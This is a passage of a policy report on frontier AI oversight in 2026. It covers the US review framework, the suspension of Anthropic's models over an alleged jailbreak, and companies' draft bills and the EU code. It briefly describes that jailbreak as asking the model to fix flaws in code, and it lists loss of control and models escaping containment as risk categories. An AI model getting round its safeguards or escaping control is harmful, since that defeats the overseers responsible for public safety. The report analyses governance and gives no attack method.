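Giving the NSA responsibility for the threshold made deference to developers less likely on that point. The agency breaks into computer systems as part of its work, so it needs much less help from a developer to judge a model's hacking ability than a health ministry would need to judge a model's knowledge of viruses. It still needs access to the model, and because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is sensible. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, has only a consultative role, which BGR notes was missing from the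 May draft.

Staying out of the framework carries no formal penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's briefing for clients, that companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took a much more forceful step under different powers. Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as its newer Mythos 5 but more safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

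On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

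The two sides disagreed about the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, known weaknesses, and it found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model.

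Commerce did not defer to Anthropic. It had an account of Fable's weaknesses from another source, and Anthropic, in its later post about restoring the model, traced the technique to a report from Amazon. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, but it also builds competing ones, so its interests were mixed. It may have come close to being the second expert with an opposing bias in Krishna and Morgan's model. Even so, the government's strongest action against a frontier developer seems to have started with information from another large technology company.

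It is unclear how far the government checked that information. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers reached that opinion of the original safeguards before 12 June, the Commerce Department overrode its own testers; if they reached it later, the department acted before checking, which can be reasonable when the danger is urgent. The public knows the researchers' opinion only from Anthropic, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month.

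The department relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

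Anthropic had also added a new classifier to screen requests, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stopped harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic's account is right, the developer supplied the remedy as well and officials tested it, which is closer to consultation than to deference.

The aftermath may matter more than the 18 days. Anthropic promised to give the authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the work. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared playbook for responding to them. The dispute had been over whether one jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a product. The government showed that it could stop a release based on its own judgment of severity, and the four companies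 then took on the job of defining how to measure it. Officials could still reject the companies' scale, but they would need one of their own.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead released a preview to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

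No law or formal order backed the request, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible given the timing, but OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's worry or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

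Officials may have tested GPT-5.6 thoroughly during those two weeks and been satisfied, or they may have accepted OpenAI's assurances. Neither the government nor OpenAI has published anything that would show which happened. The delay shows that the government had power over the release, but not that officials used the time to form their own judgement.

### Did five companies design the threshold?

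Officials spent July turning the order into a framework and talked to companies about it. At the end of the month, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a blog post by the software vendor Enterprise DNA based on a TechTimes investigation, alleged that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were "co-designing" the threshold that would determine which models faced review. If true, this would be a clear case of interpretive authority, with the companies deciding what counts as dangerous. But the post is wrong on at least one basic point, since it describes the review as mandatory.

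On the morning of 4 August, before officials presented the finished framework at the White House, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details" of it, according to people familiar with the plans.

Other reporting largely explains the conflict. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), citing Politico, dates their edits to late July, and the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the three companies submitted them jointly. Semafor's sources were probably talking about the completed version, which The Information reported officials had invited the companies to review that day. A company that had edited a draft in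 July might well not have known by 4 August which of its edits had been kept.

The reporting therefore supports a list of three companies, not five. The longer list matches the companies that let CAISI test their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), so someone may have confused the two arrangements. A White House official told Axios that the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies, but didn't name them or say what they had contributed.

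The three companies edited the framework, while the NSA director is responsible for the threshold, and no reliable report shows any company setting it. However, the framework and the threshold overlap. Stan, relaying the Financial Times, reported in early July that the talks with companies covered benchmarks as well as timelines and access. The framework also has its own description of a covered model. According to people briefed on it, such a model is closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, rather than downloading it as they can an open one. If the July draft had similar wording, the three companies, whose leading models are all closed, had a chance to comment on which models the review would cover.

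Establishing more than that would require comparing the July draft, the companies' edits and the final text, none of which the White House has published. Even a close match between the edits and the final text would not by itself show deference, because Trump had ordered officials to design the framework with developers, and a company that points out an unworkable confidentiality clause is doing what consultation is for. An edit would be evidence of deference if it changed which models the government sees, or for how long, and officials accepted it without a reason of their own.

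### Rules that outsiders cannot read

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), citing another source, reports that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The officials told the companies that they would not publish it. The order made the cyber tests secret but not the framework, and a White House official explained that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

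The document's contents are known only through people who were briefed on it. Developers should submit models as close to launch as possible. The government would keep them in high-security environments, log everyone who used them and limit employees' access during the review. Officials from several bodies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, so a company could not be sure whether the document applied to a given model.

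Developers of open models object to their exclusion from the framework as well as to secrecy. Nolan found that even companies working on open models were unsure whether they could submit one for review. Some fear that customers will come to see review as a mark of government approval and prefer closed models that have it. The exclusion could also help these developers, since they avoid a month's wait and the cost of compliance. It's hard to say which effect will be larger before anyone knows how customers treat reviewed models.

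The framework's omission of open models is awkward for the government. A check before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours. Including open models would not have covered the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, because their developers had little reason to volunteer them, but it could have covered American ones.

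Secrecy may also leave the government with less information. Industry figures told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer their models, because they did not know enough about what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

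In September that group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of its release by early December. Meanwhile, the review had begun to take shape. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA had a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

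The administration was more open about a separate arrangement that leaves most of the work to the companies. On 29 September Trump signed the self-policing accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads or senior executives of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, bring in an external auditor and have a committee of its board read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed deadlines. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will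 choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. However, financial auditors work to accounting standards that the companies do not write, and AI has no equivalent yet.

### Too much deference or too little

Many critics of the American review worry that the government is too strong. The Center for American Progress argues that the executive now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same status, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's, all in secret. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them. It proposes a statute that would allow temporary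 restrictions on a model but require disclosure and court review.

Anthropic similarly said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration before the August meeting to ask what standards it used, which agencies decided, what legal authority they had and how a company could appeal. Gioino reports their concern that unpredictable rules would push customers toward Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied that price mattered more, though he agreed that unpredictability made things worse.

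These complaints seem at odds with the worry that officials defer to developers. A captured government would be unlikely to switch off a leading company's best product over its objections, so the June controls are good evidence that this government can refuse a frontier developer when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that it can work out independently when it should. Anthropic raised the alarm in April, a report from Amazon apparently prompted the action in June, and three developers commented on the draft in July. Officials made the decisions, but each time companies supplied much of the information they had.

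The motive is also in doubt. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons since February, a month before it designated the company a supply-chain risk. The export controls could be read as part of an effort to punish Anthropic. The restriction on GPT-5.6 counts against that reading, because OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to wait. It is also possible that officials were truly alarmed and chose a harsher tool for a company they already disliked.

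The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides little evidence about deference to technical expertise. The department was already using Anthropic's models, so it did not need the company to tell it what they could do. The two sides disagreed over what a customer may do with a product. But the dispute shows how competition weakens the developers. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

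The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. CAISI and the NSA see only what a developer agrees to show them, but the commission can ask for internal test results that no company would volunteer, because a company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court. However, the commission is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices toward customers, so it will mostly learn about models already on sale.

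## Bills and blueprints written by AI companies

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when officials improvised the 2026 review. Between June and November, OpenAI and Anthropic produced four proposals for federal legislation, detailed enough to compare clause by clause.

OpenAI published the earliest of these proposals, the blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, in the same week as Executive Order 14409. Anthropic (2026) followed eight days later with its Advanced AI Framework. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups that objected to the secret White House rulebook, had published a rival plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*,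 in August.

| Proposal | Standards | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI writes them, working with developers | CAISI before release, plus auditors the developer hires | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | Congress overrides state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Developers write their own safety frameworks; government sets standards for evaluators | An independent evaluator, ideally a government agency later | An agency or a court, with several options | Stands unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures |
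| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Commerce has no power to set them | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Amodei, November | Safety thresholds that companies must meet | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Government, if abilities outrun safeguards | States may go further in most areas |
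| ARI, August | A federal regulator sets binding minimums | Government examiners first, accredited private firms later | Government at once, then a court | States may go above the federal minimum |

### Who writes the tests

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, pay its staff competitively and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI is ready, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. Its most urgent task would be to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. There is no agreed way to do this, so OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with developers, academics and security agencies, using measurements that the developers share.

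Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that OpenAI had specified preemption in much more detail than the measurements, definitions and trained assessors on which everything else depends. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Definitions like this can take years. In 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of which incidents count was still not settled.

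Khan's contrast is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which gives preemption only a few lines and measurement several paragraphs. OpenAI also says preemption should come once the federal framework is in place. Her point about timing is stronger. Congress can cancel state laws the day the President signs a bill, but a reliable test of self-improvement takes longer to develop. If Congress passed the preemption and measurement provisions together, companies could spend years under neither the old state rules nor a working federal regime.

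Khan also argues that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous", and that this influence would last longer than any argument over the statute. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. ARI likewise wants developers to have "real input" while the regulator sets the standards and can never lower the level of protection.

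ARI is determined to keep companies from writing the standards, but its own list of dangers shows how hard it is to avoid building on their work. The list covers everything in Anthropic's framework (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research) and adds other weapons and large-scale manipulation. ARI explains that it chose these categories with developers' current testing abilities in mind. OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan calls this omission defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcome, but also convenient for the developers.

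### Who does the testing

OpenAI assumes that a market of private assessors will emerge to audit developers, but Khan questions whether one is needed. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers in the United States. Government examiners could probably start sooner, and they would not depend on fees from the companies they examine.

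For this reason, ARI would begin with government examiners. Private firms could help later, in areas where an official had certified that there were enough qualified firms. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

In its June framework, Anthropic recognised the danger that Ball saw in private certifiers, which it called "evaluator shopping", and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggested exploring licences, but the October bill required none. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the bill evaluators could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits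 available".

The bill did improve in some ways on its main competitor, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim credits the bill with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Bullock, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, liked that it gave auditors continuing work and better access to information. But access helps much less if the developer can choose an auditor who makes little use of it.

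### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could advise against a release but not prevent it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if the law allowed 30 days for each evaluation, CAISI's staff could handle two models at a time, and five developers submitted models at once, three models could be released unevaluated. A developer expecting a bad result would therefore have an incentive to submit when the queue was long. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. She grants that avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim, but points out that neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

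Anthropic said in June that governments should have some way to block or deter dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's order to go further and make testing mandatory. Anthropic's framework lists options without choosing one. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already on sale. One optional safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, even if its scientists found a danger that everyone else had missed. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required step, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had itself found a significant danger. If Congress adopted that option, the law would require officials to defer, as they now do by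 choice.

Under the October bill, Commerce would instead have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators, and no other agency could suspend a model. A testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year would have to supply evidence strong enough to outweigh that of a frontier developer's experts in court.

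Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill required the judge to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model on sale. He may be overstating the problem, since the judge would reach that question only after finding that more than 50 people or $1 billion were at risk. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle to a ban. A model that could teach thousands of people to make a pathogen is dangerous, but Commerce might be unable to show that any of them was about to make one.

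ARI's emergency power has the opposite default. Senior officials could halt a model immediately, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI's legal test is also demanding, since the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, but the model would be off the market while the court considered the request.

Anthropic had a reason to prefer a judge, since the October bill would apparently have ruled out orders like the one that took its best models off the market in June. Bullock wrote that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers for fear that a hostile president would abuse them. Mowshowitz is harsher, and thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears the government being unable to restrain everyone. Both explanations fit the text, and a company could have both motives.

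### What happens to state law

In June Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The October bill did not meet that condition. It lacked licensed evaluators and direct agency remedies, which were among the stronger options in June, yet it overrode state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It also seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

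CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the bill represented the June framework. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's November essay, which said that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits.

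Amodei may have listened to the critics, or the October draft may never have reflected his own view. Politics had also changed between the two texts, because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A stronger bill suits the next Congress better than the weak bill with preemption that suited the outgoing one.

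Support for preemption is not by itself evidence of company influence. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for preemption on the grounds that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating. A Senate draft described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state laws while imposing a duty of care on developers. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that differing rules burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to the three-year preemption in the FRONTIER Act because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

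### Two opposite charges of capture

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft that soon repeated the charge, blaming state AI laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". When Amodei published his November principles, Sacks also called them regulatory capture, according to a December Axios report.

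These charges rest on Stigler's worry that large firms use strict rules to keep out rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, said that regulation aimed at laboratories with "armies of lawyers" lets those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. He also asked who would restrain the officials with power to switch models off.

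Anthropic responds to concerns about start-ups by exempting most of them. Its June framework applies only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Khan doubts that this narrow targeting settles the matter, because a growing company would still face the compliance cost when it tries to join the leaders. That cost matters less to a company that already earns $500 million, but a heavily funded newcomer could cross the research threshold before it has any revenue.

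Sacks and others also say that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, are too close to the companies to check them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and usage credits. It could therefore meet Anthropic's requirement that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and still depend on the developer's goodwill. ARI's fee fund and revenue cap would not change this dependence, but a legal right of access would, because METR could then publish an embarrassing finding without risking future access. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, who would have access like that of employees, need this protection even more. Mowshowitz reports that companies that had promised such access were not yet giving all of it, partly to protect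 trade secrets.

Safety advocates, by contrast, accuse companies of writing weak rules to forestall strong ones. Calvin thought Anthropic's October bill would protect the public less than existing law does. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar found even the November principles too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that humans cannot control. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because careful companies can build it safely.

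The October bill fits poorly with Sacks's argument. A company trying to keep out rivals with costly rules would have little reason to draft a bill with self-certified auditors and a very high bar for blocking a model. The safety advocates' charge, or simple fear of the Trump administration, explains the bill much better. The November principles are harder for the safety advocates to explain, but they are an essay that nobody has yet turned into a bill.

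### The antitrust suit

In his first essay on pacing, dated 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. OpenAI had already asked for "legal certainty" in its June blueprint so that developers could share safety methods.

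The suit has a reasonable economic basis. If four sellers agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products and the sellers save money, whatever their motives. But American antitrust law requires an agreement, and companies that make similar statements or behave alike have not necessarily made one. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt competitors. A private pact to delay training would be much harder to defend legally. The antitrust risk was serious enough that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advised laboratories on how to avoid it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

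The companies do not seem to have acted much like a cartel that autumn. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Whether support for a rule counts against it

Economists sometimes call an alliance of moral campaigners and self-interested businesses "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from American laws against Sunday liquor sales. A business's self-interest in a rule does not make the moral case for it wrong. To judge such a rule, one has to separate what it costs rivals, what it does for the public, and what the business would do without it.

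Suppose a testing law would cost every frontier developer $40 million a year. The leading company already spends $35 million on such tests, so it would pay only $5 million more, while a rival that spends $5 million would pay $35 million more. The leader gains from the law if the rival's added expense brings it more than $5 million of business, even if the tests are useless. It also gains if the tests are excellent, because careless competitors can no longer undercut it. Since the leader would support the law in either case, its support is very little evidence of whether the tests are any good.

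Company support is evidence against a rule only if companies support bad rules more often than good ones. Suppose half of all proposed rules would benefit the public, and leading companies support 80 per cent of the bad rules and 60 per cent of the good ones. Learning that they support a rule then lowers the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to 43 per cent. That drop is a reason to read the clauses more carefully, but it is far too small to justify rejecting the rule.

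The clauses differ a great deal on these three points. Preemption benefits a company immediately, but the public gains only if the federal replacement is strong. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Amodei's call to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such a block would cost chipmakers sales and hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his support for it is weak evidence of sincerity, even if the policy is right.

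Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and would accept the other 46 to 76 days only if its rivals had to wait too. A sincere company would behave this way, because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and a company that waited alone could lose its lead without protecting anyone. A company that thought a rival was about to overtake it would also want everyone to wait, and some critics suspected that Google's progress explained the timing of the proposal. The public would benefit equally under either motive, provided that people use the wait to study the new model.

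### Sincere and strategic support

A company's conduct is more informative when the company gives something up. Anthropic's six-week delay is potentially expensive, and Amodei said that no safety incident had forced it, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company could have started training in November anyway. Its $20 million gift to the group backing pro-regulation candidates is easier to verify. The rival fund planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The gift makes it hard to believe that Anthropic secretly wants no regulation, but it does not show which rules the company wants.

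Private drafts are better evidence than essays because a company writes them for the legislators who will vote on them. Anthropic did not expect the public to read its October bill, which asked Congress for less than the company's public framework had. A defender could say that the bill was an opening offer designed to get through a Republican Congress. That explanation will be easier to test in January, when Anthropic will no longer need Republican leaders to bring a bill to a vote.

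*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes how the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills in April 2026 on who should pay when AI causes a catastrophe, so the industry did not have a single position. In Washington, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Whether this reflects well or badly on Anthropic depends on whether it wanted the bill stronger or weaker. Either way, if the sources are right, three senators from two parties held back a bill because one developer was unhappy with it, which is closer to a veto than to consultation.

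Congress could take Amodei's five principles, keep the licensed evaluators and the power to block training, leave out preemption, and ask each developer whether it still supports the result. A company that wanted the safety rules for their own sake would have little reason to object, so withdrawing support would show that preemption was the part it wanted. Developers might expect this test and say yes while hoping that the bill would die, so their lobbyists' private requests for amendments would be better evidence than their public answers.

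## Rules on frontier AI in the European Union, Britain and California

While Congress considered proposals, the European Union and California already had binding rules for frontier developers. Britain had no such law, but it had a stronger testing body than either. All three governments consulted the companies but gave them very different amounts of influence.

### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act states in broad terms what developers of general-purpose models must do. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" (the danger of large-scale harm), must also test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Legislators added these provisions late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and left the details to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the Act, while others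 must show this some other way.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives model developers the leading role in drawing up the code and everyone else a supporting one. The European Commission nevertheless gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Developers still had access that others lacked. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It found that the experts who chaired the drafting groups held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the campaigners' sources, never saw the minutes. They could submit questions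 to large plenary meetings through an app, where participants voted on which ones to put forward. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a drafter who spends an afternoon with a company's engineers will learn far more about what they want than about what a writers' association wants when it has one question in an online poll. There was also a good reason for the workshops, since only the developers could tell the drafters whether a testing rule would work inside their companies.

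The Commission also hired three outside firms to help run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award. The second firm was owned by Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third was a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders told the campaigners that the firms collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. Because hundreds of organisations commented, a busy drafter may have read only the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The campaigners disagreed and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

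### What changed between the drafts

The second draft, of December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked EU governments, in identical words, to make assessing it optional. The third draft, of March 2025, did so. Developers would have to assess the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and they would judge for themselves whether it was. The third draft also loosened the copyright chapter, replacing a duty to check whether other people's datasets were lawful with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

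Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that protection of fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that legislators must have meant the model rules to cover those rights, because developers must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains, legislators wrote that definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it when they added the rules on models.

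The companies got a change they had asked for, which is consistent with influence but does not prove it. The experts may have thought discrimination was easier to judge once a model is used to screen job applicants, which other parts of the Act cover. The new Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules. The developers did not get everything they wanted. A source at a non-profit told the campaigners that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but the final code requires it for most of the riskiest models.

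The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are very close to the four dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed two years earlier, in the paper with several lead authors from the developers. The Act's preamble mentions all these dangers and also discrimination. The drafters therefore chose from a longer legal list roughly the dangers that developers already tested for. Developers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but the code gives them much more freedom there.

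### Signatures as leverage

The code is voluntary, so its drafters needed the companies to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts. One civil society participant told the campaigners that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

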